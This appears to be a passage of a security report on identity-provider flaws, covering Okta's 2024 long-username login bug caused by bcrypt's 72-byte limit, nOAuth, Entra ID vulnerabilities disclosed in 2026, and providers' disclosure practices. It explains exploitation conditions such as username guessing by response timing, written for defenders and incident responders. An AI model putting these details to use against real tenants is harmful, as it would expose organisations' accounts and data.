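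Descope recommends that applications send a confirmation link to the email address before merging two accounts. This would stop nOAuth and would have stopped the 2024 attackers, who could not read the victims' email. It would not stop someone who had bought the domain, since the link would go to the buyer. In that case the application needs other evidence, such as a login with the original method.

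### What the victim's organization can do

As with the actor-token flaw, Ana's company cannot block these attacks with its own login rules, because nobody logs in to its tenant. The companies affected in 2024 had no Workspace tenant where they could set rules or read logs.

An Entra ID customer can try to detect nOAuth by comparing Entra ID's sign-in logs with the design tool's login records. If the tool recorded a login by Ana but Entra ID did not, someone may have entered her account from another tenant. This works only if the tool's developer supplies records that include a username or email address, because Entra ID's sign-in logs do not include the subject. Differences between the two systems' clocks make the records harder to match.

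The customer can also ask the developer specifically about nOAuth. A general security certification is not enough, because Semperis found vulnerable applications whose developers held one. Some developers also wrongly believed they had fixed the problem. Woodruff therefore suggests that customers test applications themselves, using two tenants and their own accounts, after checking that their contracts allow it. If an application fails and its developer will not fix it, the only protection is to stop using the application.

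A company can protect itself against fraudulent Workspace accounts by registering its domain with Google before an impostor does. The KrebsOnSecurity reader whose domain two impostors had targeted eventually registered it, proved that he owned it, and kept the account open. A company that is shutting down can delete its accounts at outside services before it gives up its domain. Its former employees usually cannot delete those accounts because they lost access when they left.

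## Okta's 2024 login flaw for long usernames

Between 23 July and 30 October 2024, an outsider could log in to some Okta accounts with the right username and any password. The flaw affected only usernames of at least 52 characters, and only under several further conditions. It let an outsider into a tenant through that tenant's own login page but did not open a way from one tenant to another, so it fits neither the definition of cross-tenant impersonation nor Okta's different use of that phrase. Like the other cases, it came from a mistake in the provider's code. But because the intruder had to go through an ordinary login, customers' settings and logs were more useful than against the actor-token flaw.

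### Passwords that Okta does not keep

Okta can let a customer's Active Directory check passwords, much as OneLogin does with its connector. Okta calls this delegated authentication, and it is on by default for customers who link the two systems. According to Okta's *Delegated authentication with Active Directory*, Okta sends the username and password to an agent, a program that runs behind the company's firewall. The agent passes them to a domain controller, a server that runs Active Directory, and tells Okta whether the domain controller accepted them. Customers can delegate logins in the same way to directories that use LDAP, a common protocol for looking up users.

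If all of a company's agents go offline, they can't check passwords, so Okta keeps a record of each successful password login in a cache on its own systems. During an outage, Okta compares a new login with this record and can admit a user for up to five days after their last successful password login. According to Okta, this stops working if the user changes their password or the company disables the account.

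The record contains a hash instead of the password. A hash is the fixed-length result of a calculation that is easy to repeat and impractical to reverse, so Okta can recognize the same details when someone enters them again, without storing them. In the faulty version, Okta joined the user ID, username and password into one string and hashed it with the bcrypt function.

### Why any password matched

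Bcrypt is deliberately slow, so that someone who steals a list of hashes cannot test guesses quickly. It first mixes its input into 18 blocks of 32 bits each (Provos and Mazières, 1999, *Eksblowfish Algorithm*), for a total of 72 bytes. Many versions of bcrypt silently ignore any input beyond that.

This rarely matters for a password alone, because few people choose one longer than 72 characters. But Okta put the password last. Suppose Ana's company makes usernames from employees' full names:

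```
user ID    00uA1b2C3d4E5f6G7h8I                                  20 bytes
username   anastasia.fernandez-villareal@labs.company-a.example  52 bytes

total  72 bytes
password   not read
```

Bcrypt reached its input limit at the end of the username, so it did not hash the password that followed. Okta combined the username with the same user ID no matter who entered it, so the hash matched the one in the cache for any password.

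Okta's (2024) advisory gives the 52-character threshold and names bcrypt, but omits bcrypt's 72-byte limit and the length of the user ID. Scott (2024) assumed a 20-character ID, which leaves exactly 52 characters for the username. A sample ID that Brian quoted on Okta's developer forum, in *Is User Id unique and always 20 character length?*, is also 20 characters long, although the person who replied warned that Okta does not document the format and might change it.

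In *What Okta Bcrypt incident can teach us about designing better APIs*, the software developer Mykola arrived at 53 characters for the username and 19 for the ID. This error is easy to make because the advisory's title refers to usernames "above 52 characters", while its list of conditions has "52 characters or longer". The second wording fits a 20-character ID.

Mykola also noticed that somewhat shorter usernames were at risk, because bcrypt would have read only the first few characters of the password. The table assumes a 20-byte ID and a password drawn from the 95 characters on a standard English keyboard.

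| Length of username | Password characters that counted | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 3 | 857,375 |
| 50 | 2 | 9,025 |
| 51 | 1 | 95 |
| 52 or more | 0 | Any password worked |

Okta can limit repeated requests and lock accounts, which would have hindered someone trying thousands of combinations. For a 51-character username, though, an attacker needed at most 95 guesses, and probably fewer, because many passwords begin with a capital letter. Okta's advisory does not mention these shorter usernames.

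### What had to be true for the attack to work

Okta lists six conditions, all of which had to hold:

- The customer used delegated authentication with Active Directory or LDAP.
- The login did not require multifactor authentication.
- The username had 52 characters or more.
- The user had logged in successfully before, which left a record in the cache.
- Okta used the cache first, which could happen if the agent was down or unreachable, for example because of heavy network traffic.
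- The login took place between 23 July and 30 October 2024.

Okta revised the advisory on 4 November to clarify these conditions, but press reports misstated them. Engadget's *Okta vulnerability allowed accounts with long usernames to log in without a password* interpreted the fourth condition as requiring the victim to have logged in before on the same browser. The cache was on Okta's side, so an intruder could have used any computer. TechRadar's *Okta fixes a rather embarrassing, but very serious, password flaw* suggested that criminals could get in by creating a long username, but it was the victim's existing username that had to be long.

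The username would have been the easier part for an attacker to get. Okta usernames can be up to 100 characters long, and many companies use email addresses, which an outsider can often work out from an employee's name. An outsider may also have been able to confirm a guess by timing Okta's response. Rapid7's *Username Enumeration in Okta SSO Del Auth through Response Timing* (2019) reported that, with delegated authentication, Okta answered in about 80 milliseconds when a username did not exist and about 730 when it did. Okta may have changed this by 2024.

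The outage was harder to arrange. An attacker who could not disrupt the company's network had to try during an outage that fell within five days of the victim's last password login. How serious the disruption had to be is unclear. Okta's description of the cache refers to a loss of all agents, and according to its support guidance, a login fails if the answer takes more than four seconds. That suggests a slow agent would normally have produced an error, but the advisory also mentions heavy traffic, so a lesser disruption may have been enough. A company with several agents was less likely to lose them all at once.

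### Settings that would have stopped it

Customers that required a second factor from everyone were not exposed, but many did not require one. *Okta's Ongoing Commitment to Secure By Design* (Bradbury, 2024) reports that 66% of users and 91% of administrators of Okta's workforce product logged in with multifactor authentication in January 2024. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, presents these rates as unusually high, but about a third of users still logged in without multifactor authentication. The figures cover all customers of the product, so the share may have been different among those who used delegated authentication.

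In September 2024, partway through the period, Okta began requiring a second factor for its Admin Console, where administrators change a tenant's settings, though it temporarily exempted some tenants. After that, an intruder who logged in as an administrator with a long username might have been able to open that person's ordinary applications but not to create accounts or change login rules.

In response to the flaw, Okta advised all customers to adopt multifactor authentication, preferably a phishing-resistant kind such as a security key. Any second factor would have protected against this flaw, but phishing-resistant ones also protect against fake login pages that ask for a password and a code.

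Okta's software can also fail to enforce these settings. In a separate flaw, which lasted from 17 July to 4 October 2024, an attacker with a valid username and password could bypass a customer's login conditions for a particular application. According to Okta (2024), the attacker had to use a program or browser that Okta classified as an unknown device. The conditions at risk included network and device-type restrictions, and authentication requirements set outside the tenant's general session policy. The two flaws overlapped for more than ten weeks, but Okta did not report that anyone could combine them. Customers that required a second factor in their general policy were better protected than those that required it only for individual applications.

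### The July release and the October repair

Okta attributes the bug to a standard software release on 23 July 2024. An older forum exchange suggests that the release changed the hash function. In *Syncing password from AD without delegated authentication*, Vincent (2017) asked how employees could log in if his company's agents failed. The reply, apparently from Okta staff, described the same cache and the same three fields, but hashed with SHA-256. SHA-256 processes the whole input, so a different password would have produced a different hash at any username length.

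The July release therefore probably replaced SHA-256 with bcrypt, although Okta has not confirmed this. The change made sense because SHA-256 is fast, so a thief could test guesses against stolen hashes much more quickly than with bcrypt. The mistake was passing the old three-part input to a function with a length limit. Okta could have kept bcrypt by hashing only the password and storing the result under the user's ID.

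Okta already used bcrypt for the passwords it stores itself, and it now tells administrators that only the first 72 characters of such a password count. But testing the new cache with a wrong password would have exposed the fault only if the username was long, because with a typical username the cache correctly refused the login.

The programming library Okta used may have made the mistake easier to miss. In January 2025 Mykola reproduced the error with six bcrypt libraries for five programming languages. The official Go library and one of the two Java libraries rejected the overlong input. The other four, for Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, cut it at 72 bytes and accepted the wrong password. Mykola argues that a security library should reject such input by default, but still holds Okta responsible for how it used the function. Okta has not named its library. If the library had rejected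 long input, the software would have reported errors for long usernames, and Okta would probably have found the problem within days. Storm-0558 had benefited from a similar mistake by Microsoft's developers, who assumed that a library performed a check that it did not.

Okta discovered the flaw internally on 30 October, after it had been in production for 99 days. Okta fixed it the same day by replacing bcrypt with PBKDF2, another slow hash function, which accepts input of any practical length. Okta made the change in its cloud service, so customers had nothing to install.

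### What customers could find in their logs

Okta asked customers who met the conditions to search its System Log for unexpected logins between 23 July and 30 October by users with long usernames. Most customers could do less after the actor-token flaw, because reading the directory left no record. The search was still difficult in several ways.

Okta keeps System Log events for 90 days, but the flaw lasted 99 days. When the advisory appeared on 1 November, customers who relied on Okta's copy could look back only to about 3 August. They had already lost events from the flaw's first 11 days, and they lost another day of events for each day they waited. Customers could keep events longer by sending them to an outside system, which Okta's *Log streaming* recommends for compliance. Rules for securing US defense systems now require administrators to export Okta's logs (STIG Viewer, 2025).

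Searching for affected logins took some work. Okta's *System Log filters and search* lists operators for matching and comparing text but none for measuring its length. Okta had supplied a ready-made search for the application-policy flaw a month earlier but did not include one in this advisory. An administrator could list the users with long usernames and then look up each one's logins. The advisory specified usernames of "greater than 52 characters", so anyone who followed it literally would have missed those of exactly 52, as well as slightly shorter ones that an attacker might have reached by guessing.

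An attacker's login would have looked like a successful login by a real employee. The best clues were its network address and time, especially if it happened during an agent outage. The System Log records when delegated logins time out, which helps show when such outages occurred.

Customers also had records on their own servers. The Okta agent logs each login it handles, and Okta notes that a domain controller updates the user's last login time when it checks a password. A login that Okta approved from its cache should have done neither. The agent's log was the better evidence, because the next genuine login overwrites the time on the domain controller. Okta's *Delegated authentication* says the System Log shows how long each request spent at the agent and the domain controller, so a missing value might also have indicated a cached login. These records would not have proved an intrusion,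 since real employees also log in from the cache during an outage, but they would have narrowed the search to a small number of logins that the company could ask those employees about.

### Whether anyone exploited the flaw

Okta's advisory neither reports exploitation nor rules it out, and Engadget noted that the company had not said whether anyone was affected. TechRadar wrote, without giving a source, that there was no evidence of abuse. The security firm Hunters (2024) announced on 7 November that it was searching customers' systems for signs of an attack and would notify anyone affected. No case has been publicly confirmed. The conditions needed to exploit the flaw make widespread abuse unlikely, but Okta, which could have searched its own records for every tenant at once, has not published the results of any such search.

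Okta lists no CVE identifier for this flaw in its advisories, although it lists one for a flaw in its Windows software announced the same day. Under the policy Bradbury set out in October 2024, Okta issues a CVE if customers must install an update or can reduce the risk in some other way, or if attackers are actively exploiting the flaw. The lack of a CVE is therefore weak evidence that Okta knew of no attacks, though Okta could have overlooked one.

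Bradbury defends the policy as sparing customers alerts about risks they cannot reduce, and acknowledges that it means some vulnerabilities will never become public. Seven months earlier, the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended the opposite, that every cloud vulnerability receive a CVE. The long-username flaw supports the Board's position because customers had logs to check even though they had nothing to install, and Okta was deleting the oldest logs every day.

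## Entra ID in 2026: severe flaws and short advisories

Microsoft has come closer than Okta to the Cyber Safety Review Board's position that every cloud vulnerability should receive a CVE. In 2024 the company decided to issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install, though these entries can contain very little information.

In 2026 Microsoft announced at least six critical flaws in Entra ID, three of them with the maximum score of 10.0. Nobody has publicly documented any of the six as cross-tenant impersonation, although the advisories are too brief to rule it out. Customers know how the actor-token flaw worked because Mollema published a full account. When Microsoft finds a flaw itself, customers depend on what it chooses to publish.

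### What Microsoft published about CVE-2026-69836

On 20 August 2026 Microsoft (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-69836, a flaw in Entra ID with a score of 10.0. Robert Fitzpatrick, a Microsoft engineer, had found it. Microsoft (2026) explained the technical cause in a single sentence, attributing the flaw to "deserialization of untrusted data" and adding that an unauthorized attacker could use it to execute code over a network.

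Programs often send each other structured data, such as a user record with a list of groups. The sender turns the record into a string of bytes, and the receiver rebuilds it in a step called deserialization. Some formats let the bytes specify what kinds of object the receiver should build, and building certain objects makes the receiver run code. A receiver that accepts such bytes from an untrusted sender may run that sender's commands. Developers usually prevent this by accepting only plain values, such as text and numbers, or a fixed list of harmless object types.

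The rest of the advisory is mostly ratings and standard text. It lists the affected product as Microsoft Entra ID, which comprises many services, without identifying the faulty one. It doesn't give the dates when the flaw entered production, when Fitzpatrick found it or when Microsoft fixed it, so customers know only that the fix was in place by 20 August. It also doesn't describe any signs of misuse to look for in their logs.

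The flaw's 10.0 score did little to distinguish it. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches Exploited Entra ID Vulnerability* (2026) counted 22 security updates from Microsoft that day, most of which required nothing from customers. Five other flaws also scored 10.0, including one in Exchange Online. A second critical flaw in Entra ID, CVE-2026-69851, let attackers gain unauthorized privileges.

### Exploited, then not exploited

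Microsoft initially marked CVE-2026-69836 as exploited. Markovic (2026), in *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)*, noted that the company had not disclosed who carried out the attacks, when they began or how many organizations they affected. Shane Barney, chief information security officer at Keeper Security, told SC Media that security teams should collect their login records from the "exposure window" and look for unusual tokens and privileged access. The advice was reasonable, but Microsoft had not given the dates of that window.

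On 21 August Microsoft changed the entry to "No" and added that nobody had exploited the flaw. In its revision note, Microsoft called this a correction but gave no reason. Jones (2026) reports in *Microsoft discloses maximum severity flaw in Entra ID* that the company offered no immediate explanation. According to The Circuit, a newsletter for security professionals, Microsoft said it had applied the label by mistake. It is still unclear whether someone filled in the wrong field or investigators withdrew an earlier finding. The first seems more likely, because Microsoft reversed the label within a day and described the change as purely informational.

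The correction may not have reached everyone who saw the original label. Microsoft's data on the advisory shows a notification for the first version but none for the second. A security team that relied on these notifications could have kept searching for an attack that Microsoft no longer believed had happened.

The new statement is also firmer than the one about the actor-token flaw, for which Microsoft reported only that it had found no evidence of abuse. Microsoft again did not describe the records it based the new statement on.

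### What code inside the identity service could do

An actor token let an attacker impersonate users to a Microsoft API without changing how the API worked. Someone who can run code inside an identity service may also be able to change what the service does.

If an attacker's code ran in the part of Entra ID that issues tokens, it could request a token naming Ana and her company's tenant, and Entra ID would sign it with a current key. The token would pass the payroll application's checks of its signature, issuer, audience, tenant, subject and expiry time. Keeping the signing key in hardware that never releases it would not prevent this, because the hardware signs what the service submits. The code could also skip the company's Conditional Access rules, and perhaps the step that records the sign-in in the company's log.

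The same programs serve many tenants, so the attacker could then name a user in another company. This cross-tenant impersonation would not require a stolen key or an application that fails to check the tenant.

Whether CVE-2026-69836 allowed any of this depends on where the faulty code ran and what it had permission to do. A service that only prepares usage reports might have been unable to request a token. Barney told SC Media that an attacker with this level of access could issue tokens and impersonate service principals, but this assumes the code could reach the token-issuing service. Microsoft's ratings indicate that the damage could have spread beyond the faulty component, but not where.

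### Other critical flaws in 2026

The table lists five of the six flaws. It omits CVE-2026-69851, the second one from August, which SecurityWeek describes only as a critical elevation of privilege.

| Month in 2026 | Identifier | Score | Type of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | CVE-2026-24305 | 9.3 | Improper authorization |
| April | CVE-2026-35431 | 10.0 | Server-side request forgery |
| May | CVE-2026-42901 | 10.0 | Origin validation error |
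| August | CVE-2026-69836 | 10.0 | Deserialization of untrusted data |
| September | CVE-2026-62916 | 9.1 | Authentication bypass through an alternate path |

The January entry is the shortest. Its summary in the MITRE record only repeats the title, "Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability". CISA added that it knew of no exploitation, but that an attacker could automate the attack and gain total control of the affected system.

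The April flaw was in Entitlement Management, a part of Entra ID that lets a company bundle access to groups, applications and shared files into packages that employees or outside partners can request. Server-side request forgery lets an attacker make a server send requests of the attacker's choosing, which other systems on the provider's network may accept because they trust that server. Microsoft classified the effect as spoofing but did not specify who or what an attacker could have impersonated. STAR Labs' *Microsoft Entra ID Entitlement Management Spoofing Vulnerability* (2026), a security company's copy of Microsoft's data, marks the flaw as not exploited. Microsoft (2026) again told customers they did not need to act.

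The date of the April fix is uncertain. Both heise online's *Microsoft patches vulnerability with highest risk rating in Entra ID* and the security company ZeroPath date it to 23 April, the day Microsoft published the CVE. But Microsoft published the CVE for the actor-token flaw 49 days after first fixing that flaw, so the April fix may also have come before publication. Lutra Security's *Microsoft Entra ID Entitlement Management Spoofing Vulnerability* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE identifier on 2 April. This doesn't establish when Microsoft learned of the flaw, since companies can reserve identifiers in advance.

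STAR Labs' *Microsoft Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) lists the May flaw as an origin validation error, which means that software did not properly check where data or a request came from. The actor-token flaw could also be described that way, but the resemblance may be superficial because the category covers many different mistakes.

The September flaw let an attacker bypass authentication through another route into Entra ID. According to STAR Labs' *Microsoft Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability*, the attacker needed no existing privileges, and nobody had exploited the flaw. Such a bypass could allow impersonation, but Microsoft did not disclose whether this one let an attacker act as a particular user or reach more than one tenant.

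Customers cannot tell from the CVSS scores whether a flaw's damage could cross from one tenant to another. The September flaw scored 9.1 instead of 10.0 only because Microsoft rated its scope as unchanged, meaning that the damage stays within the resources governed by the faulty component's own security controls. Microsoft rated the scope of the three highest-scoring flaws as changed. With that rating, the September flaw would also have scored 10.0, even though it could not interrupt the service. A changed scope means that the damage can extend beyond those resources, but not necessarily into another tenant.

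Other ratings make even less sense for a service that the provider has already repaired. EPSS, a widely used forecasting system, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In August 2026, its estimate for the May flaw was about 0.3%. This kind of forecast helps a company decide which of its own servers to update first, but an Entra ID customer can't use it to find out whether an attack took place before Microsoft's fix.

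### The Entra Connect Health incident

Attackers did exploit another Microsoft identity flaw in 2026, in Entra Connect Health, a cloud service that monitors the servers linking a company's own directory to Entra ID. Microsoft informed the affected customers privately. *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (Markovic, 2026) describes the notice, a copy of which Help Net Security received.

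Microsoft introduced the flaw on 23 July 2026 and discovered it on 9 November, 109 days later. It deployed a fix on 19 November and finished its investigation the next day. It notified customers after concluding that outsiders had read information about their tenants through the service's API.

They could read the tenant's identifier, name, initial domain, country and type of Entra license, and the email addresses of its technical contacts. The API also returned the time the company's own directory last synchronized with Entra ID. Reyes (2026), in *Entra Connect Health flaw exploited to read tenant metadata*, also lists administrators' email addresses and an expired certificate for an internal Microsoft service that had closed in late 2024.

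Microsoft said the flaw did not expose passwords, password hashes, authentication tokens, valid cryptographic keys, the layout of customers' own servers, or information about their Azure subscriptions. KBY Technologies' *Entra Connect Health Flaw* (2026) cites a report that the flaw could also have let an attacker change monitoring settings, but Microsoft found no such changes.

The incident was therefore a failure to protect tenants' data from outsiders, but there is no evidence that anyone impersonated a customer's user. Tenant identifiers are already public. The main danger was phishing, because the attackers now had administrators' real addresses and accurate details to mention. An administrator who received the notice gave an example of a message that would now look believable: "Your Entra Connect sync failed at 02:14, sign in to review".

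The notice could be mistaken for phishing. Microsoft advised customers to confirm it by logging in to the Azure portal and opening the security advisory there, rather than following a link in an email. In 2023, Congressman Bacon had suspected that Microsoft's genuine warning was a fraud.

Microsoft did not disclose how many tenants the attackers reached or when the attacks began. More than a dozen administrators said on Reddit that they had received the notice, and some companies that manage Microsoft products for others had received it for several clients. Customers also could not tell whether the attacks continued after 9 November. Unless Microsoft blocked them by other means, the attackers had ten more days before the fix. Microsoft had fixed the far more dangerous actor-token flaw in three days.

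Microsoft provided a script that shows administrators which details the API could have returned. The script reads the tenant's current settings, so it cannot show what the attackers saw, and its results may differ if the settings have since changed.

The administrator whom Markovic quotes noted that the flaw had no public advisory or CVE. Microsoft's policy is to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws, and this one, which exposed contact details, may not have qualified. Under Okta's policy, this flaw, which attackers had used, might have received a CVE, while CVE-2026-69836 might not have.

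### How much a provider should disclose

ZeroPath argues for short advisories in its discussion of the April flaw. Technical details are of little use to defenders once the provider has fixed the service, and they could help attackers find the same mistake in similar services. This risk is serious on shared platforms because customers of those services have to wait for their provider to act, while a company that runs its own software can install an update before attackers study it.

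One reason for longer advisories is that a fix does not undo an earlier attack. Dmitry Sotnikov, chief product officer at the security company Cayosoft, told SC Media that customers should not take "no further action required" as proof that nothing had happened in their tenants. At the time, he and the others SC Media interviewed believed that attackers had used CVE-2026-69836, and most of them worked for companies that sell security products. The correction weakened their case for an urgent search, but customers still had no way to check Microsoft's conclusion themselves.

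Without dates, customers do not know which period of their logs to search. CipherWatch's *Microsoft Entra ID Entitlement Management SSRF (CVE-2026-35431, CVSS 10.0)*, from an anonymous security site, suggests checking the past 30 days of audit logs for unexpected changes to access packages and newly added outside organizations. These are sensible things to look for, but the 30-day period is a guess. If the flaw had existed for a year, the search would miss most of that time.

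Two other notices show that a provider can disclose more without publishing an attack method. Okta found its long-username flaw internally, as Microsoft did with its own flaw in August.

| What a customer might want to know | CVE-2026-69836 | Entra Connect Health | Okta's long-username flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the flaw began | No date | 23 July 2026 | 23 July 2024 |
| When the provider fixed it | By 20 August 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 30 October 2024 |
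| Which part was faulty | Only "Entra ID" | The Connect Health API | The cache for delegated logins |
| Whether attackers used it | Yes, corrected to no | Yes | No statement |
| What to check | Nothing | Changes to Connect Health and unusual administrator activity | Logins by users with long usernames |

Okta disclosed far more without a CVE than Microsoft did with one in August, so a policy on when to assign CVEs does not determine how much customers will learn.

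Reports by outsiders can also give customers something specific to check. On 1 March 2026, the security company Silverfort told Microsoft about a flaw in Entra Agent ID, which manages accounts for AI agents. Someone with the Agent ID Administrator role could take ownership of an unrelated application's service principal and add a password or certificate to it, which in some cases led to Global Administrator rights. The attacker had to hold that role in the victim's tenant first, so this was not cross-tenant impersonation. According to ThaiCERT's *Vulnerability in Microsoft Entra Agent ID Could Lead to Privilege Escalation*, Microsoft had completed the fix by 9 April. Because the published report explained the method, customers could search their logs for unexpected owner changes and new credentials on privileged accounts.

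The argument for short advisories justifies withholding the attack method, at least for a time, as Mollema did until two months after Microsoft's first fix. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the dates of exposure. Customers need to know when Microsoft introduced a flaw so they can decide which logs to keep and search, and attackers can do little with that date once Microsoft has removed the flaw.

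If Microsoft published dates for every critical flaw, thousands of customers might spend days looking for attacks that never took place. Microsoft could prevent much of this work by explaining why it believes nobody exploited a flaw, including which records it searched and how far back they went. Each customer could then decide whether its own data justified another search.

### AI tools and the number of flaws

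AI models can now find large numbers of software flaws. SecurityWeek reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for about $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw. Microsoft's October 2026 updates fixed a record 1,411 vulnerabilities, according to Reyes's site, 0dayNews. This total covers many products and does not show how many of the flaws AI found or how many were in cloud services. Microsoft credited Fitzpatrick with discovering CVE-2026-69836 but did not describe his method.

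Linux's source code is public, so anyone can use a model to examine it. Only Microsoft and those it gives access can do the same with Entra ID's source code. Outside researchers can still probe the running service, as Mollema did, but a model that can read the code has an advantage over one that cannot. If Microsoft uses this advantage, it should find more flaws in Entra ID before attackers do. Customers would be safer, but a larger share of what they know about its flaws would come from Microsoft's own advisories.

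## What the cases share and where they differ

Okta's long-username flaw is the only one of the eight flaws below that customers could certainly have blocked with a login setting. Providers repaired five of the eight within 17 days of learning about them. Attackers used at least three of the eight. Nobody has published how long five of the flaws existed before the providers learned of them.

### The eight cases side by side

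In the table, the time from report to fix starts when an outsider reported the flaw, or when the provider found it if no outsider reported it. "Unknown" means the provider has not published that detail.

| Case | Check that failed | What the attacker needed first | Could customer settings have stopped it? | Would customer logs have shown it? | Who found it | Report to fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
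| Entra ID actor tokens, 2025 | Whether the token came from the tenant it was used on | Any tenant, the victim's tenant identifier and one user's netId | No | Changes usually, reads never | Outside researcher | 3 days | None found by Microsoft |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Whether the signing key was valid for company accounts | A Microsoft consumer signing key | No | Only with a premium license | A customer noticed the attack, and Microsoft found the cause | 11 days to reject the stolen key, 17 to the last step | Yes |
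| OneLogin connector, 2025 | Who owned the storage bucket for logs | A trial tenant, an Amazon account and another customer's misdirected logs | Perhaps, by limiting where the server could send data | Only as an employee's normal login | Outside researcher | 182 days | None reported |
| Google Workspace, 2024 | Whether the verification code belonged to the address | The victim's work address and any other mailbox | Only by registering the domain with Google first | No | Disputed | 3 days according to Google, about a month according to a victim | Yes |
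| nOAuth, 2023 onward | Whether the email address belonged to the user | Any tenant and the victim's email address | No | Only in combination with the application's records | Outside company | Still incomplete in May 2026 | None reported |
| Okta long usernames, 2024 | The password | A long username, no second factor and usually an outage | Yes | Yes, as a normal login | Okta | Same day | No statement |
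| CVE-2026-69836 in Entra ID | Whether incoming data was safe to process | No login | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft | Unknown | None, according to Microsoft |
| Entra Connect Health, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft | 10 days | Yes |

Of OneLogin's 182 days, 78 passed before the report reached its security team, which then needed the other 104. Mollema reported the actor-token flaw to a response center that opened a case the same day, so part of the difference comes from how each company received reports. OneLogin needed at most 53 days for its later flaw, which exposed application secrets.

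### The time before anyone reports a flaw

A short interval between report and fix shows that a provider acted quickly once it knew about the flaw. It doesn't include the time before the report, when an attacker could use the flaw and nobody was working on a fix.

Only two of the flaws have exact dates for both their introduction and their repair. Okta's lasted 99 days, and the one in Entra Connect Health lasted 119. The providers knew about the flaws for only about ten of those 218 days, so finding them sooner would have helped far more than repairing them faster.

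The missing check that Storm-0558 exploited probably dates from 2022, so it lasted between six and 18 months before the mail service rejected the stolen key. Nobody has published a starting date for the actor-token, OneLogin or Google flaws, or for CVE-2026-69836. The two exact figures may be lower than typical, because a provider can more easily trace a flaw to a recent release than to a decision many years old.

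### Recurring causes

Several of the flaws depended on services or keys that providers had already decided to retire. Azure AD Graph had passed its announced retirement date when Mollema tested it. The service that issued actor tokens was officially retired in 2018, according to Practical 365, but was still running in 2025. The key Storm-0558 used was two years past its planned retirement. In each case, the delay spared customers or the provider some disruption.

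Some of the flaws came from new code, however, so retiring old systems faster would not have prevented them. Okta's flaw arrived in a routine release that probably replaced a fast hash function with a slower, safer one, and Microsoft introduced the Connect Health flaw in July 2026. New code can also make an old weakness dangerous. The 2016 consumer key could open company mail only after the mail system began using the shared endpoint.

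Providers also exempted their own services from the rules they gave customers. They had a practical reason, since one service often has to act for a user in another, as when Exchange creates a group in Entra ID. OneLogin similarly trusted any caller with a valid directory token and sent that caller the customer's signing key.

Such exemptions explain much of the table's column on customer settings, because login rules can't stop an attacker who bypasses the login. In the Okta case, however, the attacker had to go through the login.

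The most common cause was that one component made a valid check and the next took the result to prove more than it did. This happened in at least six of the eight cases:

- Azure AD Graph received a genuine actor token, but for the wrong tenant.
- Exchange Online's library confirmed a signature, but the key was for consumer accounts.
- OneLogin's connector found a bucket with the right name, but a stranger owned it.
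- Google received a genuine verification code, but for a different address.
- Applications vulnerable to nOAuth received a valid token, but nobody had verified the email address in it.
- Okta's cache found a matching hash, but the password had played no part in it.

Tests with ordinary, consistent data would have passed in all six cases. A test can expose this kind of mistake by combining two genuine items that don't belong together, such as a token from one tenant and a user from another. Mollema found the actor-token flaw with this test. Microsoft could easily have run it, and could also have tried a consumer key on a company mailbox, which outsiders could not do. But someone has to think of each mismatch and know that the interface exists, so undocumented interfaces are especially easy to miss.

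Weak identifiers made some attacks easier and others possible. Random netIds would not have fixed Azure AD Graph, because an attacker could still have read them from guest accounts. But in nOAuth, the changeable identifier was the flaw. Storage bucket and domain names have a similar weakness, because a new owner can take over a name that other systems still trust.

### Which flaws become public

All eight flaws are public because someone found and disclosed them. The table therefore cannot include flaws that providers repaired quietly, that attackers still use in secret, or that nobody has noticed.

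Five of the eight cases involve Microsoft. It has a very large number of customers, and specialists such as Mollema have studied its products for years. It also publishes CVEs for critical cloud flaws that some competitors would leave unannounced. The cases therefore don't show that Microsoft's identity platform is less secure than others, or that providers missing from the table have safe platforms.

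The selection also favors flaws that researchers can test legally and cheaply. The outsiders who found the actor-token, OneLogin and nOAuth flaws could all use their own tenants. Flaws that require a stolen signing key or access to the provider's internal network are probably underrepresented.

The column on exploitation is the least reliable. A search that finds no abuse is reassuring only if it would probably have detected any that occurred. Suppose there was a 20% chance that someone had exploited a flaw. If an investigation would catch nine out of ten such attacks and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would catch only one in ten, the chance is still about 18%.

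A customer who searched complete audit logs for changes made with actor tokens may have come close to knowing whether an attacker had made any. Customers had no logs of directory reads to search, so they could not tell whether an attacker had read their directory.

### Public lists of cloud flaws

A larger collection of cases might better show how common these flaws are. In June 2022, Alon Schindel and Amitai Cohen of Wiz and Scott Piper of the payments company Block launched a public catalog of cloud flaws. According to TechTarget's *Wiz launches open database to track cloud vulnerabilities*, they were troubled that the industry reported cloud flaws so differently from those in ordinary software. Wiz's *Security industry call to action* had argued for such a catalog because many new flaws did not fit the existing division of responsibility between providers and customers.

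The catalog described in Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database* began with Piper's earlier list of providers' security mistakes. Anyone can propose an addition, which the maintainers check against their inclusion criteria. A proposal must include public references, a description, a severity rating and credit for the discoverers. The catalog also aims to list steps customers can take to detect or prevent each problem, which many providers' notices omit.

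This method is useful for finding cases, but it can't show how often tenant isolation fails, because the catalog covers only publicly known flaws that a volunteer has submitted. Estimating that rate would also require knowing how many services people had tested and how many flaws providers had not disclosed.

The entries can also lack the details needed for comparison. *Entra ID actor token validation bug allowing cross-tenant global admin* (sapirxfed, 2025), an archived entry on the actor-token flaw, leaves blank the period in which attackers could have exploited the flaw and whether any exploitation is known. A program that treated the second blank as "no" would report no known exploitation when the information is missing.

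Another public list, indexed by Ecosyste.ms, includes five Azure flaws from 2021 and 2022 and links each to a report by an outside security firm. Wiz wrote three of the reports, including one on ExtraReplica, a flaw that allowed access between customers' accounts in Microsoft's PostgreSQL database service. A few active research teams can therefore strongly affect which providers and products appear in such lists.

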